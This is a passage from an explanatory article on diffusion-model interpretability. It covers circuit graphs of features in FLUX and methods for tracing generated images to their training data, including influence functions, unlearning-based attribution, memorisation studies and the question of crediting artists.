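One person labelled these pictures without knowing which features had changed. When a vision-language model relabelled them, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was no longer significant. The researchers had already demonstrated the graph set on three of the eight prompts before this comparison. They picked that set by hand and the others by mechanical rules.

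Results on two other models favour the graph more strongly. The researchers trained new transcoders and selected new features for each model. The vision-language model judged all the pictures, and the table includes only those whose unmodified version it judged red.

| Model | Pictures per method | Requested colour, graph / co-activation | Object destroyed, graph / co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
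| FLUX.1 Schnell | 111 | 79.3 / 72.1 | 13.5 / 18.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 83 | 81.9 / 62.7 | 7.2 / 31.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 99 | 65.7 / 41.4 | 33.3 / 57.6 |

The direction is the same for all three models, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the pictures for the two new models come from only five and six prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph set also still destroyed a third of the objects.

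### Positions, negation and counting in FLUX

Another experiment used features that inhibit a competing concept. In the graph for a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature active on the word "dog" that lowers cat features. On dog prompts, reversing this feature alone never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 2.8 per cent of pictures, and doing both produced one in 36.1 per cent. However, the combined test used weaker changes than the separate tests, so they differed in the strength of the changes as well as in which features were changed.

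For spatial relations, the results partly match those from the small T5 model. FLUX.1 also uses T5, and in the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", its features for "left" are active across the whole phrase "red house on the left". Multiplying the activation of "right" by 10 and "left" by −10 moved the red object to the right half of the picture in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent when only "left" was multiplied by −10. At three times this strength, most pictures were unrecognisable. The researchers found no clear position features among the image tokens, so they traced the relation only partway to the picture.

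The graphs also help explain why negation fails. For "a room without a cat", FLUX.1 Schnell has text features that are active on both "without" and "empty", so it represents the negation. Yet strengthening these features left the cat out of only 12.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 8.75 per cent with no change. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. In this model, at least, negation seems to fail because of how the denoiser uses it, not because the text encoder doesn't represent it.

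Counting had a different weakness. Strengthening the features for larger numbers made the model draw more objects, but did not set an exact count. On prompts for five objects, the unmodified model drew 5.31 on average. Strengthening the features for "three" gave an average of 4.33, "four" gave 5.49, "five" gave 6.44 and "seven" gave 8.05. For "five apples", the graph contained features for every number from two to eight, which may be one reason why the count is imprecise.

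Evidence from strengthened features can also mislead. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a blue image feature contained very weak contributions from red text features. Multiplying such features by 30 turned the blue object red in 25 per cent of pictures, but more often turned the surroundings red. This shows that the features can make colours leak when they are very strong, but not that they do so at their normal strength.

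### How much the graphs leave out

In graphs for image features, earlier features accounted for 46 per cent of the target's input on average. Error terms made up 30 per cent, the original inputs 12 per cent, and pruning and thresholds the rest. The error terms combine transcoder mistakes with features outside the tracing budget, and neither has an interpretable label. Graphs for text features were more complete, with earlier features accounting for 84 per cent of the input.

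To check the graphs against the original model, the researchers removed influential features one at a time and measured how much other features changed. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. The graphs therefore give a fair idea of which effects are large. The test compared only the sizes of effects, so it does not confirm that the graphs correctly distinguish features that raise a target from those that lower it.

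The examples came from an exploratory search. Mazur and colleagues looked at about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later test succeeded. The paper therefore includes failures such as negation, but its examples do not show how often a graph of a randomly chosen feature would lead to a useful explanation.

To reduce another source of bias, people in ten experiments compared 4,099 pairs of original and changed pictures without knowing which intervention had produced the change. Three people labelled five of the experiments and agreed well, while the other five, including the colour comparison, had a single labeller. Labels from the vision-language model later showed every main effect in the same direction, but sometimes much smaller. In one experiment, the researchers suppressed features for related words such as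 "batter" and "glove" to turn a baseball bat into a plain stick. This worked in 87.5 per cent of pictures according to the human labels, and in 37.5 per cent according to the model's.

The graphs also stop after 16 of FLUX.1 Schnell's 57 blocks. They omit all 38 single-stream blocks, which would have needed 38 more transcoders. Only eight of FLUX.2-dev's 56 blocks are double-stream, so most of its computation takes place in single-stream blocks, where nobody has yet tried this method.

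## Tracing an image to its training data

FLUX.1 probably associates stop signs with red because nearly all the stop signs in its training images are red. A circuit can show how the model uses this association, but not which training images it came from. Researchers use data attribution to try to find the training images that a generated image depended on.

### What influence means

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of training images as influential for a generated picture if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer produce it. The retrained model gets the same prompt and starting noise as the original. This comparison makes sense because two models trained separately on the same data usually produce similar pictures from the same noise.

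Applying the definition directly takes too much computation, even for a small model. The researchers trained their test model on 118,287 captioned photographs from the COCO collection, which took about 16 hours. Retraining it without each photograph in turn would take about 1.9 million hours, or more than 200 years on one machine. That would test only single photographs, not the roughly 7 billion possible pairs. Stable Diffusion's training set is thousands of times larger, and each training run takes far longer.

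Searching for training images that look like the picture takes much less computation, but a similar image may not have influenced the picture. A picture of a bus may closely resemble one photograph, yet the model might have generated the same bus without it because thousands of other photographs show similar buses. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested for such false matches. They attributed a picture to the most similar training image, removed that image's influence and generated the picture again. If the new picture was still most similar to the removed image, the attribution was wrong. Such errors became more common as the training sets grew.

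### Estimating influence from gradients

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training image without retraining. For a generated picture $\hat z$ and a training image $z$, each with its caption, the estimated rise in the model's loss on $\hat z$ is

$$\Delta L(\hat z)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(\hat z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, and $L$ is the denoiser's average error on noisy versions of an image. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how this error changes with each weight. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change.

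Read from right to left, the formula starts with the gradient for $z$, which gives the direction in which the weights would move if $z$ were removed from the training data. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes this movement larger in directions where the other training images constrain the weights less. The product with the gradient for $\hat z$ then estimates how much the movement would harm the model's ability to represent the generated image.

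Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for the generated picture is (1, 1). The gradient is (2, 0) for one training image and (0, 1) for another. Without the Hessian, the scores are 2 and 1, so the first image seems more influential. If the Hessian has curvature 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the scores become 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.5 = 2, and the order reverses.

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it. One of them, TRAK, also compresses the gradients by random projection. Its variant D-TRAK replaces the usual loss with a different function, which improves the results, though nobody fully understands why. All these methods assume that removing an image changes the weights only slightly. They also score images one by one, so they can miss groups of images that matter only together.

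### Making the model forget its own picture

The influence formula gives the same value if the training image and the generated picture are swapped. Wang and colleagues therefore make the model forget the generated picture and check the effect on the training images, rather than the reverse. This takes one round of forgetting per generated picture instead of 118,287, one for each training image.

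Simply training the model to do badly on one picture would damage everything else it can draw. The researchers limit the damage with the Fisher information $F$, which estimates how much the training loss depends on each weight:

$$\theta_{-\hat z}=\theta_0+\frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\hat z,\theta_0)$$

The original weights are $\theta_0$, the new ones are $\theta_{-\hat z}$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Weights that matter a lot for the training images change little. The researchers also restrict the change to the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. They then score each training image by how much its loss has risen:

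$$\tau(\hat z,z)=L(z,\theta_{-\hat z})-L(z,\theta_0)$$

With a single, extremely small step, this score would be proportional to an influence function that uses $F$ in place of $H$. The researchers instead take a larger step and measure the new loss directly.

The method can also trace part of a picture. For a picture of a motorcycle and a stop sign, the researchers made the model forget only the area around one object at a time and found different training images for each object.

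### Leave-K-out tests

To check the rankings, Wang and colleagues generated 110 pictures with the COCO model. For each picture and attribution method, they trained a new model from scratch without the $K$ highest-ranked training images. If the ranking is good, the new model should have a higher loss on the picture, and its version of the picture should be less similar to the original. The table gives the rise in loss, multiplied by 1,000, and the CLIP similarity between the two versions. DINO is a network that measures visual similarity.

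| How the removed images were chosen | Loss rise, 500 removed | Loss rise, 4,000 removed | Similarity, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 | 0.64 |

Removing 4,000 random images raised the loss no more than removing 500. Most of that 3.5 rise must therefore come from retraining, since a generated image has a lower loss under the model that made it than under any other. Subtracting the 3.5 leaves a rise of 2.1 for unlearning and 1.3 for DINO with 500 images removed. Removing the 500 images chosen by unlearning, or 0.42 per cent of the collection, raised the loss as much as removing about 57,500 random images.

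Unlearning's lead over D-TRAK is too small to be convincing. With 500 images removed, the two methods' losses differ by less than the standard error of either, and removing the images D-TRAK chose changed the pixels more. Visual similarity also did surprisingly well, although it doesn't measure influence.

Two further results support the method. Without the protection for other concepts, removing the chosen images raised the loss no more than removing random ones. The researchers also checked whether the retrained models had become worse in general. With 500 images removed, the similarity to the original was 0.72 for the target pictures, 0.86 for pictures from related captions and 0.79 for unrelated pictures, the same as after random removal.

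Nobody can run this test on Stable Diffusion for every picture, so the researchers used versions of the model that members of their group had fine-tuned on one or a few known images for an earlier benchmark. They mixed these images with 100,000 others and used 400 generated pictures to try to find them. Unlearning did about as well as the best similarity search when the images showed an object, and much better when they showed an artist's style. However, finding images the model was just fine-tuned on is easier than finding influential ones among billions.

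### Attribution in milliseconds

Unlearning takes over two hours per picture on COCO because the software has to measure the loss on every training image. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained a small network to reproduce the rankings much faster:

1. Generate 5,000 pictures and find the 10,000 training images most similar to each.
2. Rank these images with an improved version of unlearning, which uses a better approximation of the Fisher information.
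3. Train a network to turn image and caption features into a vector, called an embedding, so that influential images end up close to the picture.
4. For a new picture, compute its embedding and look up the nearest training images.

Training compares each image's true rank, scaled so that the most influential image is near 0 and the least influential is 1, with the prediction

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cos(f(\hat z),f(z))+b)}}$$

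where $f$ is the embedding and $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers. One training example in ten is an image from outside the 10,000, with the worst possible rank, so that the network also learns to reject unrelated images.

The researchers repeated the leave-K-out test on the same 110 pictures. The last column again gives the loss rise multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Time per picture | Storage | Loss rise, 500 removed |
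|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 290 GB | 5.18 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 30 GB | 5.44 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.3 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 |
| Image and text features before training | 18.6 milliseconds | 578 MB | 4.88 |
| Trained embedding | 18.7 milliseconds | 354 MB | 5.28 |

Generating the picture itself took 21.5 seconds. After the 3.51 for random removal is subtracted, the trained embedding achieved 76 per cent of improved unlearning's effect, compared with 59 per cent for the same features before training. The trained embedding's agreement with the slow rankings was 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

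In their largest search, the researchers looked through LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, for images that had influenced pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Preparing the rankings for training and testing took about 17,000 GPU hours. Retraining was impossible at this scale, so they could check only whether the embedding matched the slow method, not whether either had found influential images. The slow method's rankings also followed the captions more closely than they had on COCO. This could reflect how Stable Diffusion learned, or it could be a flaw in the slow method that the embedding copied. Some influential images may also have been missing from the search, because the model's developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection.

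*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how removing a training image would change the denoiser's output rather than its loss, because the loss can change without the picture changing. The method uses an embedding computed from the image model's own activations, and it also runs in milliseconds. Liu and colleagues tested it by retraining, but only on collections such as COCO.

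### Why one image rarely matters in a large collection

Dai and Gifford avoided both retraining and approximation by building a different kind of model. Their diffusion ensemble has many components, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image, they switch off every component that learned from it. They then generate the picture again with the same noise and prompt. For an original picture $y$, they measure the largest change that any single removal can cause:

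$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\,d(y,y_{-i})$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the picture without training unit $i$, and $d$ is a distance between pictures. A unit can be one image, all images of one person or all works by one artist.

The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images. Removing one image, or one person's or one artist's images, changed the generated picture less when the training set was larger. The trend also appeared when each removal took out the same share of the data, so the fact that one image is a smaller part of a larger set does not fully explain it. To check that the ensembles were not causing the trend, the researchers trained 1,282 ordinary models on sets of 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, and again found smaller changes with the larger set.

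Dai and Gifford's result is compatible with the leave-K-out results, where removing certain images clearly damaged the pictures, because those tests removed at least 500 images at once. If 500 photographs of skiers all help the model draw a skier, removing all of them may change the picture a great deal even though removing any one changes almost nothing. Dai and Gifford's result therefore shows that responsibility often cannot be assigned to one image or artist, but it does not show that a picture is independent of its training data. Their largest ensemble also learned from far fewer images than Stable Diffusion did, and an artist named in the prompt may matter more than an average one.

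In October 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied which aspect of a generated picture a training image influences, in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*. For a watercolour of a dog, one training image may influence the dog and another the style, yet an ordinary influence score could be the same for both. The researchers changed one factor in the prompt, such as the style, while keeping the noisy picture fixed, and recorded how the model's activations differed at several denoising steps. They then looked for training images that produced a similar sequence of differences.

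For pictures in five art styles, 91 per cent of the top five training images had the right style, compared with 25 per cent for the best competing method. For objects, only 19 per cent were right. These results come from 30 pictures. A training image counted as correct if it showed the same style or object, so a good classifier could score well without finding any influence.

The researchers also retrained models after removing either all images in one of two styles, ukiyo-e or post-impressionism, or the same number of images at random. Removing a style raised the denoising error more for new images in that style than for new images in the other, even after they allowed for the effect of random removal. This confirms that a style's images as a group matter for that style, but provides little evidence about the ranking of individual images. In a second experiment, removing the highest-ranked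 images shifted the retrained models' weights more consistently than random removal did. The researchers did not report how much this changed particular pictures.

### Near-copies of training images

Tracing is easiest when a model reproduces a training image almost exactly, which is called memorisation. A match that close is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so researchers can establish the connection without retraining the model.

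In 2023, researchers from Google, DeepMind and three universities generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion and searched them for near-copies of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data. An automatic comparison found near-copies of 94 training images, and checking by eye raised the number to 109, or about 0.03 per cent of the 350,000. Since the researchers had picked the images most likely to be copied, the share for ordinary training images is probably lower, although another search might find copies that this one missed.

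The model copied images most often when they appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Duplicates also cause a problem when an image's influence is defined as the effect of removing it alone. If a photograph appears 100 times, the model will probably still reproduce it after one copy is removed. Each copy's influence is then close to zero, even though the photograph is plainly the source. To measure the photograph's influence, an investigator has to remove all the copies together.

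Copying can also be partial. Another group compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with 12 million of its training images and found strong similarities in about 1.9 per cent of the pictures. Some of these reused an object or a background in a new scene. Later research found that removing duplicates from the training data did not fully prevent copying. Some newer models still reproduced most of an image but changed a detail, such as the colour or pattern of a product, probably because shops publish many nearly identical pictures that a search for exact duplicates misses.

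### When the training data are missing or secret

All of this requires access to the training images. For Stable Diffusion, researchers could use LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion image links and captions. The non-profit LAION, which published the list, withdrew it in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images. In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a version with 2,236 suspect links removed.

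So few removals make little difference to most tracing attempts. Dead links are a bigger problem, because LAION distributed web addresses rather than images. If a website has deleted or replaced a picture, a researcher who downloads the collection today won't get the image the model was trained on. A search may then fail only because the source has disappeared.

Companies have not published the training data for most commercial models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the main data collections and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual images. An illustrator could learn from the summary that a company scraped the site where she posts her work, but not whether it used a particular drawing.

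Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2026), in *FrED*, estimate influence without access to the model's weights. They first score training images by their visual similarity to the picture, and lower the score of images that resemble many others. They then rank the images by facts about art, such as movements, teachers and influences, which they collected from sources including WikiArt and Wikipedia. The final score is

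$$\alpha_j=S_j\left(1+\frac{W}{k+R_j}\right)$$

where $S_j$ is the similarity score of image $j$, $R_j$ is its rank according to the art facts, and $W$ and $k$ are constants. With $W=k=10$, an image with a similarity score of 0.5 and the top rank gets 0.95, and one with a score of 0.6 and rank 100 gets 0.65.

The researchers tested the scores with 64 models, each trained on a random half of a collection of paintings. For each generated picture, they checked whether models whose halves had higher total scores also represented the picture better. The rank correlation was 0.21 for a collection with two styles and 0.18 for one with five. On the same collections, plain CLIP similarity reached 0.09 and 0.07, and the best method with access to the weights reached 0.32 and 0.33.

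FrED is better than plain similarity, but its estimates are still weak. The test also used the actual training images. Aivalis and colleagues suggest that similar images from the web could stand in for a secret training set, but they have not tested this. A web search would always return some images, even if the model had learned from none of them.

### Credit and copying

A dispute may be about whether a company trained on a work, whether a generated picture copies it, or how much the work's creator should earn from the picture. A near-copy is strong evidence on the first two points, particularly if it repeats accidental details such as a watermark or a scratch. A high similarity or influence score is much weaker evidence. An investigator can use it to decide which training images to examine, but an attribution method will rank some image first even when no single image had much effect on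 the picture.

Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that Dai and Gifford's result could upset intellectual property cases. The result would make it harder to argue that a particular picture depended on a particular artist. But it has no bearing on whether the company copied the artist's work to train the model. The company's download records could show that directly.

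Paying artists is harder still, because it requires each artist's share and not just a ranking. Wang and colleagues point out that their fast method does not measure how strong an image's influence is, or whether influence is spread over a few images or thousands. Shares are also hard to set when sources overlap. Suppose that either of two artists' works is enough for a model to learn a style. If each artist were paid according to the effect of removing their work alone, neither would earn anything, although removing both would eliminate the style. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, instead averages what each artist contributes when added, over every order in which the artists could be added. Each of the two comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit.

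Calculating such shares exactly requires a model for every combination of artists. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) make this possible in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* by training a separate add-on to Stable Diffusion XL for each of nine sources, which were four invented artists and five invented characters. A fixed rule combines the add-ons that suit the prompt, so deleting one gives exactly the model that would have existed without that source. Deleting a character's add-on removed the character from every picture. When the researchers gave a character a second, nearly identical source, the character disappeared only after they deleted both add-ons.

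Even exact removal does not determine what an artist should earn. Changing the rule that combines the add-ons moved credit from an equal split between two artists to a large share for one, although the training images stayed the same. The method also can't be applied to a model that has already learned from all its sources together, and it gives no information about the images used to train Stable Diffusion XL itself.
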